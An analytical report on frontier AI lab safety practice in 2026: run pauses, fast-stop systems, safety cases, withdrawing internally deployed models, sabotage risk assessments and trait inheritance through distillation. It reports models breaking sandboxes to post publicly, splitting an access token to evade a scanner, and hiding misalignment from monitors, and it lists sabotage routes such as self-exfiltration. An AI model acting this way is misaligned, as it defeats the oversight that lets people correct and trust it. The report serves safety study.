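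The hold comes closer to a decision gate than the pause does. The pause gave engineers two weeks to strengthen and test their defences, while the hold was to last until smaller runs had provided more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not specify how much evidence it needed, and the run was still on hold on 26 August. The pause's scope was odd, since the model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for release. OpenAI handled research models through the separate review of each workload.

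The same announcement revealed that on 7 August OpenAI had determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra without waiting for a firm answer, and many Astra training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems. This was sensible, because a false alarm would have lost the company some research time, whereas an accident with a model that capable might have harmed many outsiders.

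On 20 September, soon after the new defences were introduced, an agent in a restricted training environment got a question out to an external chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. The suspension lasted until 1 October, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead.

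During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI's version would work:

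1. The team responsible for a training run sets out why it is safe, covering the model's training, its isolation and the monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
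4. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company immediately begins to pause every run that depends on it.

The fourth step may be the most valuable. A safety case for the July tests would presumably have relied on the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated, and reviewers might well have accepted it. But the events of late May, 27 June and 5 July each gave the company a reason to doubt the sandbox. A rule like this one would have required staff to reopen the safety case before the tests resumed on 7 July. By then agents had already touched a few outside accounts, but nearly all the damage was still inside OpenAI, where the company could repair it on its own.

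*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, three layers of isolation now separate research models from the internet. OpenAI regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security team.

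OpenAI gave several reasons for treating research more strictly than public use. The models have not yet finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no human reads individually. Researchers also sometimes use far more agents than any customer would. In one case, the company used 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

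### What a fast stop achieves

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system of the same name that the 35-second stop relies on. A running agent repeatedly requests the model's next piece of output from the company's computers. Control Room keeps a central record of research jobs, and once staff or a monitor have marked a job as stopped, the computers refuse its requests. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to the computers briefly storing each permission instead of checking it for every request. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. By November it covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

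How much harm a stop prevents depends on the whole delay between a model's first harmful action and its last, which consists of the time to detect the problem, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. For a rough sense of scale, the July intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. At that pace, a group of agents would take only one or two more actions in 35 seconds.

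In September, detection and acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, and the stop took another two and a half hours. A model acting at July's pace could take about 410 actions in that time. If Control Room had existed and the person who acknowledged the alert had immediately ordered a stop, the model could have taken about 45. Almost all of those would have come before the order, so OpenAI's plan to reduce the 35 seconds between the order and the stop to zero would prevent very few more.

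Most of the remaining delay comes from detecting a problem and deciding whether to stop. Under the rules it announced in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity could therefore continue for an hour, long enough for nearly 150 actions at July's pace. An automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision, but it also means more interruptions from false alarms. These interruptions should usually be worth accepting, because a pause is one of the most reversible steps in AI development. Engineers can resume a paused run with little loss except time. The on-call staff on 27 June could have paused the test, but they let it continue.

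Averages can also mislead, because a single action may cause most of the harm. TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access key in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. The researcher could cancel the key, but stopping the model a few seconds later would not have undone the exposure.

A stop also works only on output from the company's own computers. In July the agents used one outside account to relay their traffic and another to store data. Control Room could prevent a model from sending new instructions to such accounts, but it could not delete the data, end a program already running there or, as with stolen weights, shut down a copy of the model. Fast stopping therefore cannot replace isolation, and it is most useful when isolation has mostly held, as in September.

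### Binding rules and stated aims

OpenAI has made several of these measures company rules. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, although this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the work uses. It also requires stronger isolation for any program a model writes, and it has put all frontier research jobs under Control Room. The 30-minute rule is slightly weaker, since OpenAI says staff are "expected to" pause.

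Full safety cases are still mostly an aim for OpenAI, which calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The company is reportedly already putting the recommendations into practice internally, which would include the veto and the dissenting report. Fully automatic shutdown for all severe problems is another goal, although the automatic stop for internet contact already covers one important case.

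OpenAI can drop even its firm rules, and its legal commitments are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European Union law, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. It may not cover a research model that never leaves training, and it might not have covered the research model behind most of the July attack.

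In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Such a law could let a regulator check whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring work as the company describes, and penalise it for dropping them to save time or computing power.

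## Giving staff access to a new model

Engineers try to keep a model away from the company's real systems during testing. When they give it to staff, they connect it to those systems because it can do little useful work without them. The company can revoke this access in minutes, but by then the model may have written or changed thousands of things that people rely on.

### From the training team to automated agents

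AI companies have no common sequence for internal deployment. Accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest four rough stages:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can typically do | What a withdrawal has to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | The researchers who built it | Answer questions and attempt tests in a sandbox | Very little, if the sandbox works |
| Test users | A small group, under monitoring | Work on real tasks with some real tools | The group's recent work |
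| Most employees | Engineers, researchers and other staff | Read the company's code and propose changes | Code, data and documents across the company |
| Automated agents | Programs that run with little human attention | Start computing jobs and give tasks to other agents | The same, plus work that no person followed closely |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists permissions that customers never get, such as reading private code, launching training runs and connecting to other internal AI systems. Staff also often use helpful-only versions, since the company knows who they are. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters in September that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A new model can therefore have more access and fewer restrictions at this stage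 than at any later stage.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the later stages quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that staff used it for research, model training, security and the safeguards on other models, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could use the company's computing power but had no permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who may use what. Anthropic conceded that it still had the opportunity to carry out most of the kinds of sabotage that worried the company. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's technical description, says that staff gave the model more access than earlier models, and checked on it less often, because it seemed more reliable. That is a natural response to a better model, but it lets the model do more damage on the rare occasions when it fails.

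吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that by August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running inside Anthropic at any one time. They pass tasks to one another through a shared message system, and each keeps its identity when the company upgrades the model behind it. If an agent also keeps its permissions, a new model could go from a few test users to thousands of working agents in a single software update.

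### Six weeks of use before an announcement

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. Because it was worried about the model's abilities, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. The review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure.

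According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card's chapter on alignment, specialists ran about 12 assessments in parallel during those 24 hours. They found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with its developers' intentions. But they missed its most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff later used the model.

A day of testing is too short to find rare problems. Anthropic later found that Mythos Preview sometimes got around obstacles in ways its users had not allowed. In fewer than one in 500,000 outputs, it was also dishonest about doing so or made it harder to notice. If each output carries the same independent risk, evaluators need about 1.5 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and they still have to recognise it. Thousands of staff can produce that many outputs in ordinary work, but a small team would struggle to do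 so in a day. A company therefore tends to get its best evidence about a model after giving it to staff.

Later models have followed a similar timetable. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2, which it calls "Model 3 Early". It published them on 9 November, when the model had existed for at least 47 days.

### Withdrawing a model

If a company discovers a serious problem six weeks into staff use and decides to withdraw the model, it has to revoke access, replace credentials and re-examine whatever the model changed.

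Revoking access is quick, especially with a central control like OpenAI's Control Room, but finding every version of the model takes longer. Kwon and Casper point out that teams may train internal models further on company data and adapt them for different purposes, so blocking the original could leave several variants in use. Withdrawal is also harder to complete when agents outlast their underlying model. They would presumably continue with a different model, but they might still be working from messages and notes that the withdrawn one wrote.

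The company then has to replace credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program into other systems. Replacing every credential that the model could have read is safer than replacing only the ones it visibly used. In one case at OpenAI, a scanner blocked a model's program because it contained an access token, a type of digital key. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and had the program reassemble them as it ran. A search for stored tokens could easily miss one in that form.

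Some of Anthropic's existing controls would help. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials used from outside approved network locations. Mythos Preview couldn't manage access controls, so it would have needed to find a security flaw to give itself a new account. A well-prepared company could probably replace credentials within days.

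Re-examining code takes much longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 (merging means adding code to the shared codebase). Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code in June, according to Stan (2026), in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*. These figures allow a rough estimate of the work, with three further assumptions:

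- The typical engineer merged 100 lines per working day in 2024, and so merges 800 now.
- The new model wrote half of Claude's share, and older models wrote the rest.
- A reviewer looking for hidden flaws can cover 200 lines an hour for six hours a day.

The new model then contributes 800 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 320 lines per engineer per day, and a reviewer covers 1,200. Each working day of use therefore creates slightly more than a quarter of a day of review for every engineer in the company:

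| Time in staff use | New model's code, per engineer | Review time, per engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,600 lines | 1.3 working days |
| 6 weeks | 9,600 lines | 8 working days |
| 6 months | 41,600 lines | 35 working days |

After six weeks, a company with 1,000 engineers would face 8,000 working days of review, so all of them would have to stop other work for eight days. At half the assumed review speed, it would take 16 days. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate its engineers' productivity gains, but that makes little difference here because reviewers have to read the bad code too. The estimate leaves out datasets, settings, experimental results and any research code that never reaches the main codebase.

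In practice, nobody would reread everything. At Anthropic, people review code before it enters the shared codebases, and an AI model also checks many of the changes. Investigators could therefore concentrate on code that affects security or training, and on sessions that monitors had flagged. Anthropic expects its investigators to reverse the harmful actions they find, then look for and reverse similar ones, but it has not evaluated how well such investigations work. AI reviewers could do much of the reading, but a flaw that one of them missed might also get past a similar model.

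The company could instead restore its codebase to the version from the day before staff got the model. Software teams keep every earlier version of their code, so this is technically easy, but it would discard six weeks of everyone's work, including code that people wrote without the model. A company might accept that loss after a week, but hardly any would after six months.

### OpenAI's paused and restored model

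OpenAI has withdrawn a model from staff and later brought it back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited access under monitoring, and they saw behaviour that the company's evaluations had not caught.

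Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its method on GitHub.

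OpenAI paused access because of incidents like this one. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, which helps because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to something nobody would have approved. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

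Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. However, OpenAI gave no catch rate, and the model might not repeat the same actions in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and engineers could not rebuild every situation exactly.

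"Low severity" also seems too mild a label for some of the missed actions. In one, the model connected to other live machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model from a small group, fix much of what was wrong and return it to use. It is much weaker evidence about a model that most employees and thousands of agents already rely on, because OpenAI had far less work to re-examine and the withdrawal affected far fewer people.

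Even in this favourable case, the pause did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One of the six was produced by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing at the time.

The new monitor also did not cover the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

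### The argument that sabotage is unlikely

A company can withdraw a model in time only if somebody notices the problem. Anthropic addresses this in its reports on *sabotage*, by which it means a model using its access to tamper with a company's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for possible future obligations. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

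The April 2026 update on Mythos Preview considers six ways in which a model could do this:

1. It could do safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways.
2. It could undermine one particular piece of safety research.
3. It could hide weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit.
4. It could corrupt the data used to train later models.
5. It could copy itself out of the company.
6. It could set up a copy of itself inside the company that nobody monitors.

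METR (2026) also lists sabotage at other AI developers and sabotage within governments, two risks from Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not cover use outside the company in its April update because so few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview.

The company could recover from most of these if it found out soon enough. It could repeat the research, fix the code or shut down the hidden copy. But an escaped copy would be as hard to retrieve as stolen weights, and corrupted data might already have affected a successor.

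Anthropic's argument has two parts. The first is that Mythos Preview probably would not attempt sabotage. Anthropic found no hidden goals in testing or in staff use, and it doubts that the model is good enough at keeping secrets to hide one from so many different checks. When the model did behave badly, it usually did so openly and to finish its assigned task. Anthropic was only moderately confident in this conclusion, and less confident than it had been for previous models.

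The other part of the argument is that an attempt would probably fail or leave evidence. In April, Anthropic relied mainly on AI monitors that reviewed the model's work after the fact. It argued that a model would probably either never attack or attack more than once, and that repeated attacks would give the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each one with probability *p*. Exactly one attack is most likely when *p* = 1/*n*, with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1). This approaches 37% as *n* grows, so even in this worst case, a model with many opportunities has about a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice.

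The 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks. If it does attack, the same figures give a 58% chance that it does so only once, which makes the result less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to choose its rate of attack so precisely. A higher rate would make the model easier to catch, but a lower one would make any attack more likely to be its only one.

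A single attempt is enough if the damage is permanent. Anthropic accepts this, and calls after-the-fact monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" for actions it could not recover from. By August, 吕 reported, it had a monitor that checked every agent's actions before they took effect. That month the monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or roughly 20,000. This is an important improvement because blocked actions don't have to be reversed.

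Human reviewers still see very little of what the monitors flag. In August, the after-the-fact monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 went to human reviewers after further filtering. Anthropic had reported about 50 a week in April too, when Claude was leading a much smaller share of the company's research. Filtering can also remove important cases. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both incidents, but a later filter kept them from reaching a human reviewer.

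A METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways past the April monitoring system, which caught almost none of the attacks that used the employee's best strategy. Anthropic considered the model unlikely to discover such weaknesses on its own, and acknowledged that its defences relied significantly on secrecy. Relying on secrecy is reasonable when a model does not know how the monitors work, but this model reads the company's code and messages, so staff use could gradually expose it to that information.

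METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about the tests of the model's behaviour, because Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

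That last kind of evidence doesn't exist when a company first gives a model to its staff, and it never will if the company doesn't release the model. Anthropic's "Model 2" is in this position, so its risk assessment has to rest on internal evidence alone.

In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. METR's external *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers only that section of the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but it published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. A review this late can improve the next report, but it cannot affect the decision to give those models to staff.

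### Legal duties before and after internal use begins

Three sets of rules already cover some internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large frontier developers, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can comply with the EU's AI Act. Kwon and Casper examined the rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Rules | Before extensive internal use | Once internal use is under way |
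|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company reviews its risk assessments when deciding on such use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | The same review; the company must also register with the state | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU Code | The company describes its general approach to managing risk and assesses risks during development | New assessments when a model's abilities change materially; reports of serious incidents |

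Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their review requirement comes closest to a decision gate, but the company conducts the review and makes the decision itself. No provision in the table requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it gives staff access to a model. The American laws require a public report on a new model before outsiders get access to it, but not before staff do.

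Specialists disagree about how much the European rules require. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats all three sets of rules as requiring reports on the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires detailed model reports only when a company places a model on the market. If a model stays inside the company, European regulators would mostly see a high-level description of the company's policies. However, a model may count as on the market under the AI Act once the company builds it into a working internal system, though this reading is untested.

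Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules. One is *scope ambiguity*, meaning uncertainty about which uses the law covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining the term. The threshold might be 50 people using a model all day or 5,000 people using it occasionally. A company that adds users and permissions gradually may never reach a point where it clearly has to carry out the review.

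Another gap is that regulators know less than developers about internal models. A regulator can't ask for documents about a model it doesn't know exists, and internal models produce no customer complaints or press reviews that would reveal their existence. New York's register lists developers but not the models they use internally. SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

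The quarterly summaries don't give regulators the underlying test results. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) says SB 53 empowers government bodies to verify what companies tell them, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the law for checking whether the summaries are accurate.

Voluntary access for outsiders could help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. But the company may still limit what those evaluators can tell the public. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had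 found most informative.

The remaining gap is *static compliance*, in which companies assess a model at fixed times although they change it continuously. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March, its abilities may be substantially different. But the company decides which changes count as major, and if it regards each one as minor, it has no duty to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary.

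Under the assumptions used above, withdrawing a model after three months of staff use would require about 17 working days of review from every engineer. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that companies write a report each time they give staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in it why the model is safe to deploy. If regulators received that report on the first day of use, they would at least learn that the model existed while it was still easy to withdraw.

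## What a successor inherits from the model that helps train it

Withdrawing a model from staff use does not remove its influence on its successors. By the time a company discovers a fault in the model, a successor may have learned from millions of examples that the faulty model wrote or graded. Engineers can switch off the older model in seconds, but doing so does not change the successor's weights.

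Developers may want a successor to inherit the older model's skill at programming or its habit of admitting uncertainty, but the methods that pass on these traits can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that AI agents doing development work could compromise later systems in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert".

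### Five routes from one model to the next

| What the older model does | What can pass to the successor | What record can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training data | Knowledge, style, habits, and sometimes traits that the text does not show | The text, and a label naming the model that wrote it |
| Grades answers | The grader's preferences and mistakes | The answers and their scores |
| Filters data | A bias caused by what the filter left out | The accepted data, and the rejected data if someone stored it |
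| Writes training code | Bugs, settings and scoring rules | Every version of the code, if all runs used the shared codebase |
| Provides answers to imitate | Much of its general behaviour | The answers, and the older model's weights |

The last route is *distillation*, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, usually to get a smaller or cheaper model. This overlaps with having a model write training data, but in distillation developers sometimes also train the student on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next word, which reveals more about the teacher than the text alone.

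Grading mistakes can become more common during training. If a grader wrongly rewards 1% of 10 million attempts, the successor is rewarded for the wrong behaviour 100,000 times. That share is likely to rise, because the successor learns to repeat whatever scores well. Clymer and colleagues add that a misaligned grader could deliberately fail to report harmful behaviour in the model it grades. Stored scores would show which answers the grader scored highly, but investigators would still have to work out why.

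Training code leaves the best record, but the record is useful only if reviewers can find the fault in it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, a research digest, describes a test with 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI auditor had an AUROC of 0.77, which means it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People working with AI help did slightly worse. Once someone finds a bad line of code, engineers can fix it and look up which training runs used it, but there is no comparably simple fix for a bad habit that a model picked up from a million examples.

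### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Distillation can pass on a trait that no reader would find in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They gave a copy of a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continued thousands of lists of numbers.
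3. A filter removed every output that was not a correctly formatted list. It rejected 23–38% of them, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those lists.
5. They asked the student unrelated questions, such as what its favourite animal was.

Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a student model only on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that favoured owls. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal, while a control student trained on lists from a teacher without that preference did not. The same thing happened when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning, and misalignment could also be transmitted this way. The researchers found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in a small open model.

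Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three small models and added new traits. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control student. A simple statistical test could hardly distinguish a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Some of Qwen's animal preferences also moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, the student of a teacher that favoured elephants named them less often.

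In the number experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait only if both started from the same model or from closely matched ones. A likely explanation is that giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including lists of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those lists most easily by shifting its weights the same way. In a student with different starting weights, imitating those lists would not lead to the same shift.

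A company meets this condition when it builds several models from one pretrained network, such as a programming specialist and a general assistant. It probably does not meet the condition when it pretrains a successor from scratch. Subliminal learning should therefore be a greater concern between versions of one model than between generations.

Some kinds of data, however, can carry a trait between unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which an algorithm selected part of an existing preference dataset, made up of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Several different student models became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter their users) or more misaligned after training on the selection than after training on a random part. An ordinary filter would be unlikely to produce such a strong effect by accident,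 but a misaligned model in charge of filtering might do so on purpose. As a partial defence, the paper describes a method that can reveal the hidden trait by searching for a plain-language instruction with the same effect as the data.

Traits can also survive several rounds of distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to favour owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists generated by the owl-favouring model. They trained another fresh copy on the second model's lists, and so on for ten generations. The first teacher mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and then by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues picked two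 of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable lists, so a typical trait might fade faster.

These results may not carry over fully to frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of weights added to the network. In those experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained the whole network. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4 results cannot show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. Frontier companies probably adjust all the weights when they train their main models. If so, they should expect less of this kind of inheritance than the small experiments suggest.

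### Inheritance in practical training

The evidence closest to commercial practice comes from Google DeepMind. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model. They looked at three "hereditary traits": expressing negative emotion, being confused about the date, and blackmailing in a highly contrived test. By comparing Gemini's training with that of Olmo, an open model, they traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that wrote the examples.

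The researchers then tried to remove the traits. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts eliminated both the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the same prompts did not. Presumably the remaining examples still taught the old teacher's habits, and only the new teacher's answers counteracted them. A company that wants to correct an inherited trait may therefore need the original prompts and a better teacher, and it needs to know which teacher wrote which answers.

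Habits of reasoning can pass between model families too. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes invented justifications for breaking a rule against them. Students based on small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when the training examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a filter for broken rules would have found none.

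A student model does not always inherit its teacher's traits. CTGT, a company that builds specialised models, trained students on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports that the teacher was 45 percentage points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The students became better at finance but no more censored than the American model they started from. CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, but it is plausible because the teacher and students had different starting models and the financial examples gave the students little chance to copy political censorship.

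Skills may pass to a successor more readily than values. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes researchers who trained open models on harmless answers from frontier models that had safeguards. The open models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. A company can check every answer for dangerous content and still give a successor much of the teacher's dangerous ability.

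### Training data that passes screening

AI companies screen training data for signs of unwanted behaviour. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested one such screen. Claude had to produce training examples that would make a small research model misaligned, and it could practise against a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that the researchers also saw the misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B.

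The experiment deliberately favoured Claude, which had instructions to cheat and could try again after each failure. Anthropic also has other defences besides this monitor. A model writing training data in its normal work would not have those instructions or, if the company were careful, access to the monitor. Still, the result means that a company cannot treat a clean screening report as proof that data from a suspect model is safe. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) found that another kind of harmful data survived 11 defences applied to the data itself, and it recommends auditing models after training as well.

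Screening may also fail because the effect of one dataset can depend on the others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) with two small models and an image classifier. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 "poisoned" lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 "clean" lists, which the original model had written for other users, and trained a new student on the mixture. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. With Gemma, the rate rose from zero to 98.7%.

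Adding clean data, which would normally dilute a bad influence, made the cause of the German clearer. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appeared together, so the student could link the German to either. It mostly linked it to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists had the same task but no German, so a student trained on both the poisoned and clean data had to link the German to the name.

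Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. If a student learns from P poisoned examples and N clean ones of the same kind, it should show the following fraction of the teacher's trait when the cue appears:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + N))

The constants a and c represent the pull of the student's original behaviour as numbers of imaginary examples without the trait, a with the task alone and c with the cue alone. The paper uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples, it is about 76%, close to the 72% in the experiment. The formula doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can sometimes transmit the trait without any clean data.

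The effect was smaller for misalignment, but it involved a technique meant to improve safety. When developers train a model on examples of cheating, they can add an instruction that openly asks for cheating, so that the model learns to cheat only when told to. After training on such examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions that included this instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the training examples involved cheating, the rate was 15.7%. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a standard test would have missed the change.

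Something similar could happen by accident when a company distils several specialist models into one successor. If the biology specialist has an unwanted trait, its answers act as the poisoned examples, the other specialists' answers act as the clean ones, and the subject of biology becomes the cue. The successor might then misbehave only on biology questions. Nobody has shown this in a frontier model, and Clarke and colleagues poisoned their data on purpose. But this possibility is still a good reason for companies to test the finished mixture instead of relying on separate approvals for each part.

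### Removing a trait by further training

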